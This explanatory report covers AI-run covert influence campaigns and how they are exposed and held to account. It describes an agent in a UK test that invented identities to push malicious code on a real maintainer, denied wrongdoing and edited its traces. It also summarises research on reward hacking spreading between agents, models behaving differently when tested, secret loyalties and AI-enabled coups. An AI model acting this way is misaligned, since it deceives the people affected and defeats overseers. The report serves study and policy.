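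Olejnik tested whether small models are good enough for this work. He used four that run on ordinary computers and gave each eight political personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic supporter of the far right. The models wrote 11,520 replies to discussions from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that the Zurich researchers also used, and never refused.

Another copy of one of the models scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics. Typical scores ranged from 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and the persona made more difference than the model. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, the share of strongly ideological replies from far-left and far-right personas rose from 42–64 per cent, depending on the model, to 69–85 per cent.

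Olejnik concludes that one person with a good home computer can now run a "propaganda factory", including quality control. His experiment supports this for producing text, but it had no human readers, and one of the four models in effect graded its own output. It also did not test whether the replies would persuade anyone or whether a platform would remove the accounts.

Olejnik suggests that the personas' consistency could help investigators, because real people may vary more from one topic to another. For four of the eight personas, the ideology score varied by 6 per cent or less of its average. But one persona's score varied by about 23 per cent, so a detector that looked for consistency could miss it. An operator could also tell a model to change its mood or contradict itself occasionally. Olejnik did not measure how consistent real people are, and some partisans are very predictable.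 Consistency is a reasonable idea for a detector, but nobody yet knows how many false alarms it would raise.

Olejnik expected governments to avoid commercial AI services because of the risk of exposure, and wrote in 2025 that no state was confirmed to have run a significant operation through one. The radio campaign in the Central African Republic, which Anthropic considers a Russian state operation, suggests that some operators accept the risk. They may find commercial services convenient, or they may not expect anyone to look. More careful operators may already have moved to local models.

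### When real people post the messages

Some campaigns use no false accounts. In what Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", an organiser enters an instruction, such as to oppose a tax bill, into a central app. AI turns it into thousands of different messages, each in the style of a particular supporter, and the supporters post them under their own names. The audience sees many real citizens who seem to have reached the same opinion independently.

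Parts of this system already exist. Until 2022, the app Act.IL organised volunteers to spread political messages. A newer product, LogiVote, writes a unique comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Kunst and colleagues also rely on companies' advertising, which they treat as evidence of what the companies claim they can do. The researchers did not measure how many people such apps recruit or whether platforms can detect them, and they cite conflicting evidence on how well AI can imitate an individual's style.

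Checking accounts would not expose a campaign that secretly directs real supporters, because every account belongs to the person it names. Even a perfect detector of AI text would show only that the supporters had help with their writing. The deception is in hiding the central direction, which platform rules do not always cover. Meta once defined the offence as people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Rogers and Righetti, cited by Kunst and colleagues, found that Meta later narrowed its focus to "adversarial threat actors", which leaves out many coordinated supporters who use their real names.

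Timing could still reveal the organiser's part if thousands of supporters post soon after receiving the same notification. The campaign also needs many people, and any of them can take a screenshot of the instruction. These supporters might know that a campaign is directing them but not who pays for it. A journalist could join as a volunteer, see the instructions and then investigate the company that runs the app.

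### Which old routes to exposure still work

Software reduces the chance of exposure by insiders more than by other routes, because fewer people need to know the secret. Anthropic found central systems that let people produce content without knowing one another. But an insider who leaks may now have much more to hand over. Michael Wood could tell *Ramparts* only what he had learned about the student association, whereas an operator's folder of instructions might contain the aims, targets and personas of an entire campaign. Kunst and colleagues describe leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, which revealed a "Smart Propaganda System" and campaigns aimed at Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and Taiwan's election in 2024.

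Capture also matters less when a campaign has no aircrew who can be shot down. Police can seize a server, but a sponsor can keep it in a country that will not cooperate. Local staff remain vulnerable, as they were in the Cold War, so a campaign that runs a radio station is more exposed to arrests, and to witnesses with smartphones, than one that exists only online.

A false story still has to spread, so investigators can trace its copies. American embassies once did this by collecting newspaper clippings, and a search engine can now find copies much faster. AI makes tracing harder by rewording each copy, though a distinctive claim or hashtag may survive. On balance, tracing probably works better for public stories than it used to, but it doesn't help with private conversations, which leave outsiders nothing to compare.

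Checking borrowed identities has become more useful. False experts and institutions need names, photographs and qualifications, which anyone can check in minutes. Sponsors can avoid these checks by hiring real people, as Dark Clark's operators did, but those people can talk to investigators.

Investigators can still trace covert campaigns through their payments. In the 1960s, reporters matched the names of foundations to the groups they funded. A campaign that replaces staff with software pays fewer salaries but may need hosting, web addresses and AI subscriptions, all from companies that keep records. Running an open-weight model on computers the sponsor already owns removes the need for an AI subscription. Tracing payments therefore still works well against contractors such as LKM, but less well against governments with their own equipment.

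AI could make official inquiries more or less effective, depending on whether the logs survive. With complete logs, investigators could read the exact instructions, whereas the Church Committee often had to reconstruct instructions from vague conversations that witnesses remembered differently. If the sponsor had deleted the logs, investigators might have few witnesses to question instead.

Rival intelligence services may gain the most. Soviet spies learned of many Western operations from people and documents in several places, whereas a hacker who breaks into the computer running an AI campaign might copy everything at once. The public may still learn nothing, because a service that has broken into a rival's system usually has reason to keep quiet. Share prices may still move if officials leak plans to investors, since officials would still make the decisions after software replaced junior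 staff. But few online campaigns would affect one company enough for anyone to notice.

A campaign would be hardest to expose if a few people ran an open-weight model on their own machines and used it to hold private conversations with a small number of targets. No AI company would have a record of it, and there would be no published story to trace. The platform carrying the messages might still detect the campaign from how the accounts behaved, and a target might become suspicious and ask to meet.

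## Can anyone control, or be held to account for, an AI system that acts covertly?

People who run AI agents can usually stop them once they notice a problem, but they cannot rely on instructions alone to prevent deception. In July 2026 an agent in a British government test deceived real people although nobody had told it to. Experiments also suggest that a vague goal can produce dishonest results that nobody ordered, and that machines refuse dishonest requests less often than people do. Some laws already hold people responsible for what their AI systems do, but these laws only partly cover covert campaigns.

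### An agent that invented people

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report* describes a security exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

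In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one of these identities posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing and substituted a new malicious version, which it claimed fixed an accidental mistake. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

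A human maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on people being alert.

The agent used the same method as a covert influence campaign, making a single source look like several independent voices. But it needed to persuade only one person, so it would have scored very low on the Breakout Scale.

AISI thinks the agent deceived people as a by-product of trying to complete a difficult task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The error does not fully explain what happened, because the agent also behaved this way in runs where it had everything it needed to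 solve the task as intended.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That rate is a poor guide to how often agents would do this independently, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The conditions were also unusual, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

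Stopping the agents was much easier than noticing what they were doing. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff discovered it on 28 July, when they saw unusual data leaving a test system. They ended every run within an hour, which they could do only because the agents were running on AISI's own machines. The CIA could not stop the Dominican conspirators who ignored its request to call off their plot in 1961.

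### Did the agent treat its targets as real?

The agent's written reasoning called the people it was deceiving "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to think they were, the incident would show little about how agents treat people they have identified as real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let it continue in a simulation that could not affect anyone. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person. Yet even with 16 additions, it went ahead in every run they observed. When they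 also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they accept that any underlying motive is difficult to analyse.

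Whatever its cause, this kind of reasoning makes supervision harder. A supervisor who reads that the target is fictional may see no reason to intervene, much as a president could misunderstand a report written in euphemisms. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged the behaviour in a similar incident there, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it.

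Eight models were also run through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. The other six did so in 8 per cent or fewer, and two of them never did.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because those models were also much better at recognising tests of their behaviour and may act differently when they do not suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's high rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs its reasoning correctly identified its tool results as fabricated.

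### Goals that work like hints

AISI did not want its agents to deceive anyone, but a sponsor who does want deception may be able to get it without asking. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on how this could happen.

In the first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reports to a simple computer program. The table shows how many were honest in each group. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results.

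| How the participant made the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Most people chose some dishonesty when they could set a goal and leave the method to the program, but most did not lie when they had to spell out the lie themselves.

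The last figure needs some caution because the dial had seven settings and only full accuracy counted as honest. A participant who chose at random would therefore have counted as dishonest 86 per cent of the time. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the size of the false reports instead, so the classification alone does not explain it. But some participants may have chosen a middle setting without much thought.

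The effect was much weaker when people gave instructions in ordinary language, as most users of AI agents now do. About a quarter of the 390 people in the third study said they had asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from human assistants. In a fourth study, where participants had to declare earnings for tax, they intended machines to declare 83 per cent of their income, on average, and human assistants 85 per cent.

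The larger difference was in how often the assistants complied. People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to follow instructions. The AI models carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stakes of a few cents, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current agents would behave in a political campaign. They still show that a sponsor who replaces people with machines can lose the safeguard of people refusing to cheat.

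### How delegation to AI changes an order by hint

An order by hint has to pass through several steps before anything happens, and delegation to an AI system changes each of them.

Deniability starts when someone asks for a result without specifying the method. Officials in the 1960s wanted the CIA to "get rid of" Fidel Castro. In the die experiments, participants could make a similar request by turning the dial towards profit. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

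A subordinate who is given a hint has to interpret it. CIA officers read the pressure over Castro differently, so nobody could be sure that a hint would lead to a crime. A sponsor using an AI system can reduce this uncertainty by trying the same goal on it many times and keeping whichever version gives the wanted result.

Next, someone may report back to the sponsor. The CIA officers did this in roundabout terms, but an AI agent's work normally produces a detailed record. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. However, a sponsor can delete the record or choose not to read it.

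If the operation is exposed, the person who gave the hint denies having wanted it. That denial may work better when the hint went to a machine. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) suggests that people judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if that person delegated the task to an artificial agent rather than a human. This evidence is tentative because it comes from a single, highly simplified experiment.

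A specific ban can break this sequence. Köbis and colleagues added several warnings to the models' instructions, and the most effective one prohibited misreporting the die under any circumstances. General reminders about honesty worked well on GPT-4, but the other three models still cheated in most cases. The ban worked best when it was placed at the end of each user's request, which is impractical for a company with millions of users. A sponsor who wants to be able to deny a deception also has a strong reason not to prohibit it.

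Bans don't always work, either. Mythos 5 ignored a ban in three runs. But bans are still worth writing, because without the ban it had gone ahead in every run.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A covert campaign might use thousands of agents, and in a group that large, at least one agent can still break a rule that almost all of them follow. If each of 256 agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of breaking a rule, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one did. Grimes's formula for leaks in a conspiracy uses the same reasoning. The effect of a broken rule depends on how the other agents respond.

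*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents did. The sentence worked much like a hint from a superior, because it indicated what would count as success while the instructions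 still prohibited cheating.

Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced later cheating but did not prevent it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated.

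Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the habit did not always last.

Warnings from honest agents were more effective than rejection. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, two did. If the record showed that someone had already accepted the cheat, a warning was much less effective, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated.

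The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the task, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model.

Writing code to pass a broken test is very different from deceiving voters. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and agents may have copied it mainly because it was the only example that passed. But a political campaign could create similar conditions. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, agents promoted teammates' posts that were already doing well. If one agent gained attention by impersonating a real doctor, others might copy the tactic because it worked, even if the sponsor had banned impersonation. Testing each agent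 separately would not reveal this problem.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also deceive its users on behalf of someone they do not know about. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as one that someone intentionally gives a model so that it advances a particular actor's interests without users, operators or auditors being told. A ministry that relied on such a model could serve that actor without knowing it, as the editor of a secretly funded magazine could serve its funder.

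In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set out the most serious version of this worry. They observe that anyone who seizes power has so far needed many people to cooperate. Some refuse, as General Schneider did in Chile in 1970. If AI systems did much of the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people. Someone with access to a model's development could give the model a hidden loyalty, which it might pass on to later systems it helped to build. Those systems could behave normally for years and then act together in a coup.

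Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained small open-weight models to favour a particular person in certain circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models rarely found the loyalty, but checking the training data revealed it. The research agenda also cites evidence that hidden behaviours can survive safety training.

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a widely used model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. If so, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty as the research agenda defines one, but it shows that a model can favour its owner's views before users find out.

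The evidence is much weaker for the kind of loyalty a coup would need. The trained models had a narrow loyalty that appeared only under set conditions, and even then in only 40 to 70 per cent of responses in samples of 20. A system that helped to overthrow a government would have to recognise opportunities that nobody had described to it and choose suitable actions. The research agenda treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce such a model. A plotter would also need access to the training of an important model and would have to keep colleagues from noticing.

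*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have one advantage, because a secret loyalty must favour someone in particular. Auditors can ask a model to judge the same scandal twice, once with its developer's chief executive as the culprit and once with the head of a rival firm, and compare the answers. This works only if they think of the right person, happen to trigger the loyalty, and keep the model from recognising the test.

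Punishment is least likely to deter the most capable plotters. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), an employee caught tampering with a model could go to prison, but a government, which has far more money and skill, would face mainly diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions.

### What accountability would need

To hold anyone to account for a covert AI system, investigators must establish whose it was, what that person or organisation approved, and what the system did. Someone independent must also check their findings. All of this was difficult for covert operations run by people, and AI makes some of it easier.

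Holding someone to account for an AI agent starts with knowing who runs it. The software maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive could not have known that AISI, a British government institute, was running it. AISI identified itself, notified the people affected, and worked with the website to remove what the agent had left behind, but a less scrupulous operator could have kept quiet. One remedy would be to require operators of agents that contact the public to register them with the company that supplies the model or hosts the accounts. The operator's name would not need to be public, but investigators with legal authority could see it.

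The sponsor would also have to put its authorisation in writing, as an American president must for covert action. A useful authorisation would state the goal and whether the system may invent identities, contact strangers or create accounts. A document that approved "all necessary means" would still only hint at what the sponsor wanted done. Köbis and colleagues similarly recommend avoiding ways of instructing machines that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machines would do.

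Logs need to be complete and out of the agent's reach. The Mythos 5 agent altered its public record, but AISI could reconstruct events from AISI's own transcripts. Someone must also read the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and staff did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious.

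Without the logs, the January case might never have been discovered. But finding it took about seven months, even though the company that held the logs had every technical means of searching them. A search on this scale also depends on one AI system to judge the conduct of others, so an error or a hidden loyalty in the reviewing system could go unnoticed.

Outside review is the least developed part. AISI investigated its own test and declined interview requests from Scientific American. It has since published detailed findings and arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic has an agreement with METR covering its own four cases, with an initial term of eight weeks. The agreement gives investigators wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with them. Both arrangements are voluntary, so an organisation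 with more to hide could decline.

These measures also have drawbacks. Complete logs may contain private conversations with thousands of people, and a rival intelligence service could steal the logs. A written authorisation can protect the person who signed it if the agent does something the document did not cover.

Blame may be shared as well. In the July incident, AISI chose the task and the internet access, and Anthropic had trained the model. AISI has accepted that it did not reconsider the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is a sensible standard for whoever runs an agent, because the operator can limit what the agent can reach, but it does not excuse a developer whose model disregards clear instructions.

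### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a ban on covert manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The prohibition applies if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

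The ban covers systems that have this effect, whether or not they were designed to. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, so a sponsor can't escape the ban simply by saying it meant well. But the authorities have to show that people would have decided differently without the system, and the same problem makes covert campaigns so hard to evaluate. A false news site that hardly anyone reads would probably not fall under the ban. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would cover many government operations.

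Other parts of the Act require disclosure. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. LKM would have to label the articles on its false news sites or name someone responsible for them. The Act also requires automatic logs for "high-risk" systems, which include some meant to influence elections. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

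American law is more scattered. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign sponsor to register with the government. If software abroad does the work, there may be nobody in the country to register. A California law in force since 2019 prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their votes. The law requires intent, so it applies more readily to a deliberate campaign than to an AI agent that deceives people without being instructed to.

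Under another California law, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot defend a civil case by arguing that the system acted autonomously. A property company whose agent invented local residents could still dispute that it caused any harm, but it could not escape liability just by blaming the agent.

### Sponsors who ignore the rules

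One objection is that the sponsors who matter most will not obey. Russian operators who forge documents will not file a written authorisation, and the Chinese teams that run open-weight models on their own machines do not need an AI company's permission. Strict duties could even put law-abiding organisations at a disadvantage while hostile governments carried on as before.

The objection holds for governments that control their own staff, models and computers, but it is weaker for campaigns that depend on companies that courts can reach. Politology paid for American AI models, and LKM is a French business. Requiring suppliers to know their customers and keep records would not stop a determined intelligence service, but it could push the service towards less convenient tools or contractors who are easier to expose.

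Some covert acts by AI systems also have no hostile sponsor. AISI is a public body that exists to find dangerous behaviour, and its agents still deceived strangers. Organisations like AISI will probably follow rules about permissions, monitoring and logs, so those rules could prevent such incidents or at least shorten them.

Rules that honest operators follow would also make false excuses less convincing. If operators normally kept their agents' instructions and logs, a company that blamed its agent for a covert campaign would have to produce them or explain why it could not. A foreign government could still refuse. Investigators would then have to rely on payment records, defectors and its operators' mistakes, as they did before AI.
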